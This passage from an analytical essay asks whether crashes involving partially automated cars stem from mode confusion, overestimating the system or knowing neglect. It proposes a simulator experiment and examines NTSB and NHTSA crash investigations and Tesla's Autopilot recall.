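The same is true of lessons on the car's limits. A driver who hears a list of things the car will hit may start watching the road because she is frightened, even if she already knew everything on it.

A remedy's success is evidence for one cause only to the extent that the remedy would have failed if the cause were different. Hecht and colleagues' messages would probably help confused drivers, bored drivers and drivers who had become careless, so the messages' success is weak evidence of which problem the drivers in the simulator had.

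A mode display that fails to change drivers' behavior can be more informative than one that succeeds. Suppose researchers install a new display and confirm with freeze probes that almost every driver now knows which mode is on. If drivers still look away as much as before, mode confusion can't have been causing much of the looking away. Without the probes, researchers couldn't rule out that the display failed because nobody read it.

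### An experiment with two displays and two descriptions

The best way to compare the causes is to vary both in the same experiment. Half the participants would get a clear mode display and half a weak one. Within each half, some would read an accurate description of what the system can do and others an inflated one. Both assignments would be random.

The simulated car would have only Level 2 automation, like nearly all cars on sale. A nudge of the wheel would switch off the automated steering but leave the speed control on. Lorries would occasionally drift towards the lane line, giving drivers a reason to nudge the wheel. With the clear display, the whole instrument panel would change colour and a voice would announce whether the driver or the car was steering. With the weak display, a small icon would turn grey. Neither display would respond to where the driver was looking, so the clear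 one could not serve as a reminder to pay attention.

Both descriptions would state the duty to supervise in the same words. They would differ only in how they presented the car's abilities, much as Singer and Jenness's two sets of material did. Everyone would have a phone that received messages.

Whenever a driver looked away from the road for more than three seconds, the simulation would stop, the dashboard would go blank, and the driver would answer the three questions about the mode, the stopped car and the driver's duty. The simulation would also stop at random moments while drivers were watching the road, so that pauses would not always follow a look away. The systematic review recommends combining freeze probes like these, which show what drivers believe, with coded behaviour, which shows what they do.

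The table gives invented rates of long look-aways per 100 minutes, on the assumption that only one cause is at work.

| Cause | Clear display, accurate description | Clear display, inflated description | Weak display, accurate description | Weak display, inflated description | Answers at a look-away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode confusion | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 | Often wrong about the mode, mainly after a nudge |
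| Overestimation | 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 | Right about the mode, sure the car would stop |
| Knowing neglect | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Right about the mode, the limits and the duty |

All three causes produce the same figure when the display is weak and the description is inflated. A researcher who films owners of one such car on the road gets data for only that column, so she can't tell the causes apart. She would need data for the other three columns to do that.

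Real results would probably reflect a mixture of the two explanations. If both errors matter and work independently, the clear display and the accurate description would each help, and drivers who had both would do best. One error could also worsen the other, because people who expect a lot of the car may check the instruments less and so miss more mode changes. Wrong answers about the mode would then be most common among drivers with the weak display and the inflated description. Look-away rates alone would show that this combination was especially bad, but researchers would need the answers about the mode to see why.

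Equal rates in all four groups would suggest knowing neglect, but they could also mean that the displays and descriptions didn't change anyone's beliefs. The random questions can check for this, because drivers with the weak display should get the mode wrong more often and those with the inflated description should expect more of the car. If they don't, the experiment has failed to create the errors it was meant to compare. Boredom could also produce equal rates, so the researchers could pay some participants for each message they answer. Payment should make drivers look away more if they are choosing to do so, but not if their attention is merely drifting.

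The random questions would also provide an estimate of how many drivers are confused or overconfident, whether or not they look away, which the two invented populations in the previous section lacked. With that estimate, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a confused driver in each group will look away. Plum and Shi suggest that this chance may depend on the display's design.

The pauses are the weakest part of the plan, because drivers would soon learn that looking away stops the drive and prompts questions. The researchers should therefore give most weight to each driver's first look-away, and test an extra group without pauses to see how much the questions change behaviour. They would need a lot of participants, since many would give only one useful answer.

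## What crash investigations and recalls can show about the cause

Crash investigators study real failures, in cars that usually recorded part of what happened. They can often establish from the recordings which mode was active. But they can't pause a drive to ask the driver which mode she thinks is on, so they have to infer what she believed from what she did, how long she had to react and what she says afterwards.

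### What a car records

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has published some of the most detailed public information on these recordings. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) is its final report on two crashes eight days apart in early 2024. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit a stationary vehicle at night at more than 70 mph. One person died in San Antonio and two died in Philadelphia. The recorders showed no braking or evasive steering by either driver or either car.

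Each car had several recorders, and they captured different parts of the crash.

| Recorder | What it stores | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag module | Speed, pedals and steering for 5 seconds | Worked | Worked |
| Driver-monitoring module | Direction of gaze for 5 seconds, and one photograph | Worked | Worked |
| BlueCruise module | Vehicles detected, warnings requested and road images from the last 2 seconds | Recorded nothing | Worked |
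| Continuous data sent to Ford | Speed, mode and alerts, every second | Stopped 5½ minutes before the crash | Missed the whole trip |
| Data sent to Ford when something changes | Mode, eyes on or off the road, and alerts | Last entry 6 seconds before | Last entry 23 seconds before |

US rules do not require carmakers to record whether a Level 2 system was on. The NTSB says that without Ford's help, neither its investigators nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was active.

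Even a complete set of these recordings would leave gaps in the evidence on mode confusion. The data sent to Ford show when the mode changed, but not whether the driver or the car changed it. This matters because a driver who switches the system off on purpose is much less likely to think it is still on. The Philadelphia car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but it did not record whether the warning reached the driver.

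The driver-monitoring module also stores gaze data only while BlueCruise is on. If a driver wrongly thinks BlueCruise is on and looks away, this module has no record of where she was looking.

Gaze data can mislead investigators too. The module recorded the Philadelphia driver looking at the windscreen for the last five seconds, but its photograph showed her holding something that looked like a phone, apparently at the top of the steering wheel. When NTSB investigators had another person sit in the same model of car and look at a phone held there, the system consistently classified him as looking at the windscreen.

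### From the active mode to the driver's belief

If Level 2 was on and the driver wasn't watching the road, she is more likely to have overestimated what the car could do, or to have knowingly neglected to watch, than to have confused its modes, especially if the car has no Level 3. Her attention may also have drifted, or she may have been drunk.

Investigators have to take mode confusion seriously if they have evidence that the system was off or overridden and that the driver acted as though it were on. A driver who looked at her phone with the system off was not necessarily confused, because people also do that when they know they are driving manually. Letting go of the wheel or waiting for the car to steer through a bend would be stronger evidence of confusion.

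When recordings are missing, investigators can sometimes test which modes were possible. After a fatal Tesla crash near Spring, Texas, NTSB (2021) took a similar car to the site and found that cruise control would switch on there but automated steering would not. A test like this can rule out a mode, but the driver may still have thought that mode was on.

### Williston and Mountain View

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot hit a lorry's trailer near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The NTSB reported on the crash in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The lorry driver had failed to give way, and the NTSB attributed the Tesla driver's lack of reaction to "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It also found that Autopilot's design let drivers disengage from driving for long periods, according to ISHN's trade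 press article *Driver errors, overreliance on automation, led to fatal Tesla crash*.

In its 2026 report, NTSB explains that it inferred disengagement in several earlier cases, including Williston, because the drivers had not responded to obvious hazards they had time to avoid. That is good evidence that the drivers were not supervising, but it doesn't establish why. They may have trusted the car to brake for anything in its path, or they may not have been looking.

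NTSB's wording makes the cause seem clearer than it is. The 2026 report defines over-reliance largely as poor monitoring, so using it to explain poor monitoring comes close to the circular reasoning that Flach warned about. NTSB probably also means complacency or excessive trust, but at Williston the main evidence for either was the inattention itself.

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot hit a damaged crash barrier on a motorway in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. A strategy game had been active on his phone during the commute. The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports that Autopilot had steered towards the same spot days earlier and he had corrected it in time. He had told relatives that the same thing had happened there several times.

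The NTSB blamed the crash on the system's limitations and the driver's lack of response, which it attributed to over-reliance and distraction, probably by the game. It now cites the crash as a clear example of intentional misuse.

Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF) disagrees with part of that analysis. Its paper *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles* argues that "distraction" is the wrong word, because it implies that driving was still the man's main task and something briefly drew him away from it. He may have stopped paying attention to the road for much longer. The institute prefers "inattention", which leaves investigators to ask why he was inattentive.

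CIEHF also disputes NTSB's finding that the driver's familiarity with the car played no part in the crash. NTSB appears to have meant that he knew how to operate Autopilot. CIEHF says his familiarity may have been the problem, because every commute that ended safely could have strengthened his trust, even after the car had made mistakes.

The driver's history at that spot is consistent with both explanations. He had seen the fault himself, so ignorance of that limit can't explain why he wasn't watching there, which makes knowing neglect more plausible. But he had caught the error before, and may have thought it too rare to worry about or expected to catch it again. CIEHF's diagnosis of over-trust is reasonable, but it rests on much the same facts as NTSB's, and nobody could ask the driver what he had been thinking. Mode confusion has little support here because Autopilot was on.

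### The San Antonio driver

The driver in San Antonio survived, and his car's data make it possible to compare the explanations more closely. The road was straight and lit, and at his speed the stopped Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds. He was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at the road three times, for a total of one second. He later told Ford's representatives that he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

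The car had also alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This seems slightly too high, because an alert came only after at least five seconds of looking away, so most of the glance that triggered the first alert must have come earlier than that. Even so, he was looking away for a large part of the last 30 seconds.

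Mode confusion is unlikely. The driver told the police that BlueCruise was on, and it was. Earlier in the trip, the car had twice switched from hands-free to hands-on mode and prompted him to put his hands on the wheel. Each time, it detected his hands within two seconds, so he was at least responding to mode changes.

Overestimation is harder to rule out than the NTSB suggests. The board concluded that the driver understood the system because he had bought the car new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and seemed knowledgeable when he spoke to Ford. But the owner's manual did not say that, above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control was designed not to slow for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. The manual did say that emergency braking, a separate system, could detect stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, although it warned of poorer performance at night.

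A driver could easily read the manual, cover thousands of miles and still expect the car to brake for a stopped Honda. NTSB's evidence doesn't show whether this driver knew it might not. CIEHF's objection to the Mountain View finding applies here too, because familiarity with a system is different from knowing where it fails. NTSB itself says later in the report that continued use can teach drivers to trust a system and disengage from driving.

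He may also have thought he was supervising well enough. Checking a navigation screen can feel like part of driving, and the car gave him no alert in the last five seconds because even a 0.2-second look at the road reset its timer. If so, he knew he had to supervise but misjudged how much attention that took, rather than deciding to ignore the road.

### Alcohol and a phone in Philadelphia

The Philadelphia driver was driving at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal limit of 0.08. She had also used cannabis, though the test could not show how recently.

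BlueCruise had been in hands-free mode for 86 seconds, and the driver told the police the car was in "auto drive", which was roughly right about the mode. The phrase might also mean that she thought the car drove itself, but it is too vague to establish this.

NTSB blamed impairment and probable phone use, which it attributed to over-reliance and misuse. It treats the phone's position as a sign that the driver was avoiding the car's alerts. She may have been, but people also hold phones at the top of the wheel without thinking about a camera. Alcohol slows drivers' reactions with or without automation, and NTSB could not determine how well she knew the car. The evidence is therefore consistent with knowing neglect, but it isn't enough to distinguish that from drunkenness or from overestimating what the car could do.

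Prosecutors later charged her with homicide while driving under the influence. The case was pending, with no trial date, when Newsday published a report on the investigation.

### When the driver's foot overrides the car

In some crashes the driver had switched automation on and then overridden its speed control by pressing the accelerator. A driver who didn't realise she had overridden it would have been confused about the mode, even if she knew she had switched Autopilot on.

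In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control but left the automated steering on. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee later testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to warn him and brake if it detected something ahead.

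That testimony first suggests overestimation, because the driver seems to have thought that Autopilot would stop for an obstacle at the end of the road. But it also fits mode confusion if he hadn't noticed that his foot was overriding the speed control, or didn't know that it could. He would have described the same expectation in either case. Even a driver who knew that the pedal overrode cruise control might expect emergency braking to work as a separate safeguard.

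Knowingly neglecting the road may also have contributed, because a driver who reaches for a phone usually knows he has stopped watching it. His trust in the car could have made that seem safe enough.

In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver, McGee, 67%. The verdict left Tesla owing about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal. The jury had to decide whether Tesla's product and warnings were partly to blame, but not whether McGee was wrong about the mode or about what the car could do. It could have found Tesla liable in either case.

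The crash into a family's home in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 is harder to explain. Michael Butler's Tesla went straight on where the road ended at a junction and hit the house, killing Martha Avila. He told police he was using Full Self-Driving and told paramedics the car was on Autopilot, according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). According to an arrest affidavit, he said he was making a food delivery, changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out".

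NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirms that the driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) before he overrode it by flooring the accelerator. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), citing case documents, says that he overrode it seconds before the crash. The car crashed at more than 70 mph on a road with a 30 mph limit.

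*Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Associated Press, 2026) contrasts the driver's statement to police that the system was on with the finding that he pressed the accelerator. Both could be true, because someone who remembers switching the system on might honestly tell police that it was on. *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the findings support Tesla's argument that the driver's action caused the crash. The findings don't show why he pressed the pedal, and the table lists the main possible reasons.

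| Explanation | What fits | What would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Mode confusion | He said the car was driving itself | Whether he knew he was pressing the pedal and what he thought it would do |
| Pedal error | The accelerator was fully down | Whether he pressed it suddenly when he needed to brake |
| Loss of consciousness | He reportedly said he had passed out | Medical evidence, and any video from inside the car |
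| Deliberate acceleration | The accelerator was fully down | Earlier pedal use, and evidence of a motive |

Mode confusion alone poorly explains why the driver pressed the accelerator to the floor, since a driver who thinks the car is driving itself has little reason to do that. Mode confusion could explain why he then failed to brake or steer, if he was conscious and did not realize he had pressed the pedal.

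In a pedal error, the driver means to brake but presses the accelerator. When the car speeds up, she may press harder, thinking she is braking. According to a Tesla executive quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the accelerator was still down after the crash in Katy. A pedal error could explain this, but so could an unconscious driver's foot resting heavily on the pedal. The same article says the police report described the driver as not drunk.

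InsideEVs describes another crash that may have involved pedal error. A driver using Autopilot came up behind a minivan and accelerated, and the Tesla's emergency braking came on. He pressed the accelerator harder, to 95%, and hit the minivan. The car then left the motorway at up to 114 mph and hit a pickup truck. One would expect a driver who mistook the accelerator for the brake to press harder as a collision approached, but the pedal data alone can't rule out a deliberate act.

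Prosecutors have charged Butler with manslaughter, which they still have to prove. NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

### The Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to change Autopilot's software. The recall, number 23V-838, followed an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator.

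Tesla's recall filing describes the defect as controls that might not be prominent or extensive enough to prevent drivers from misusing automated steering. Its description of the crash risk covers two different failures. Drivers may not stay responsible for the car and ready to intervene, or they may not recognise that automated steering has been cancelled or was never on.

The first failure could come from overestimation, knowing neglect or drifting attention. The second is mode confusion in the narrow sense. The filing lists both as risks but gives no estimate of how often either happens. Tesla said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis, so the recall isn't an admission about the cause of any particular crash.

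The update addressed both failures. It made visual alerts more prominent and simplified how drivers switched automated steering on and off, which could help a confused driver. It also added checks on drivers' attention and suspended automated steering for those who repeatedly failed them. If crashes fell after the update, investigators could not tell from the total alone which change had helped.

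NHTSA published numbers when it closed the investigation in April 2024. It had reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 because, for example, the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. It sorted the other 467 into three groups:

| Type of crash | Crashes | Share of the 467 |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 | 45% |
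| Car left the road in low grip, such as on a wet surface | 145 | 31% |
| Car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off automated steering | 111 | 24% |

NHTSA found 111 accidental deactivations that ended with the car off the road, which is the most useful figure here for studying mode confusion. Road studies had recorded only a handful of accidental deactivations, all with researchers in the car, and none led to a crash.

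However, NHTSA classified the driver's action and its result, so the figure is not a count of confused drivers. A driver may switch off automated steering by accident and realise it at once, but too late. Another may jerk the wheel in panic, which switches off the automated steering and sends the car off the road. To identify mode confusion, NHTSA would need to know what each driver thought in the seconds between the action and the result.

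The figure could also leave out confused drivers. NHTSA set aside crashes in which Autopilot was not in use, and these might include crashes where the driver thought she had switched it on but had not. That exclusion makes sense in an investigation of how Autopilot performs, but it removes some of the clearest possible cases of mode confusion.

The 211 frontal crashes are consistent with the over-reliance seen at Williston and San Antonio, but their causes are just as uncertain. The group would include both a driver who saw an obstacle and waited for the car to brake and one who was reading messages.

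When NHTSA closed the old inquiry, it opened a new one to examine whether the recall had worked. It was concerned about crashes in cars that already had the update, and about parts of the remedy that owners had to turn on themselves or could reverse.

Its more recent investigations of Full Self-Driving mainly concern the car's own performance. One, covering 3.2 million cars, began with crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers in fog or other poor visibility, according to the Associated Press. Another covers 58 incidents in which cars using the technology reportedly broke traffic laws. A driver who waits for a warning in fog may be overestimating the system, but the system's failure to give one doesn't show that the driver was waiting for it.

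### Which crashes investigators see

Investigators mostly study lapses that ended in a crash, and these can differ from ordinary lapses. Suppose overestimation causes 10,000 long glances away from the road and mode confusion causes 100, but the confused drivers are ten times as likely to crash each time because nobody is steering. Mode confusion would then account for about 1% of the lapses but about 9% of the crashes. A researcher who had only the crash records would overestimate how common mode confusion is. But a regulator trying to prevent deaths might still be right to give it more weight than its 1% share of lapses.

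Crash databases also depend on which crashes carmakers hear about. Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain serious crashes if Level 2 was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes by the end of 2025, about 85% of the total, according to NTSB, while Ford had reported 35. Tesla learned of most of its crashes from data its cars sent automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from the driver's post on an online forum. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when NTSB contacted the company.

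Comparing those totals is therefore a poor way to judge whose drivers over-rely more. The 30-second rule also makes mode confusion harder to study. If a driver presses the wrong button, thinks Level 2 is on and drifts into another car, the maker need not report the crash because Level 2 was never in use. The NTSB wants new cars to record refused attempts to switch the system on, which would help investigators find some of these drivers, but not those who pressed an unrelated button.

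Detailed investigations are also rare. The Associated Press counts 46 special NHTSA investigations over a decade into Tesla crashes involving driver assistance. Investigators choose crashes partly for being severe or unusual, so the sample is not representative.

The drivers at Williston and Mountain View died, so investigators relied on evidence from the cars and phones and accounts from relatives. Surviving drivers can explain what they did, but they have reasons to be careful about what they say. The San Antonio driver, through his attorney, declined NTSB's interview requests, and the board could not interview the Philadelphia driver either.

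A driver may blame the car to reduce her own liability, and admitting that she thought it could drive itself may mean admitting that she wasn't watching. McGee had less to lose when he testified because he had already settled with the people suing Tesla, but by then six years had passed since the crash.

Police officers often reach a driver before her lawyer does. They could ask what she expected the car to do, and write down her answer before telling her what the car recorded.
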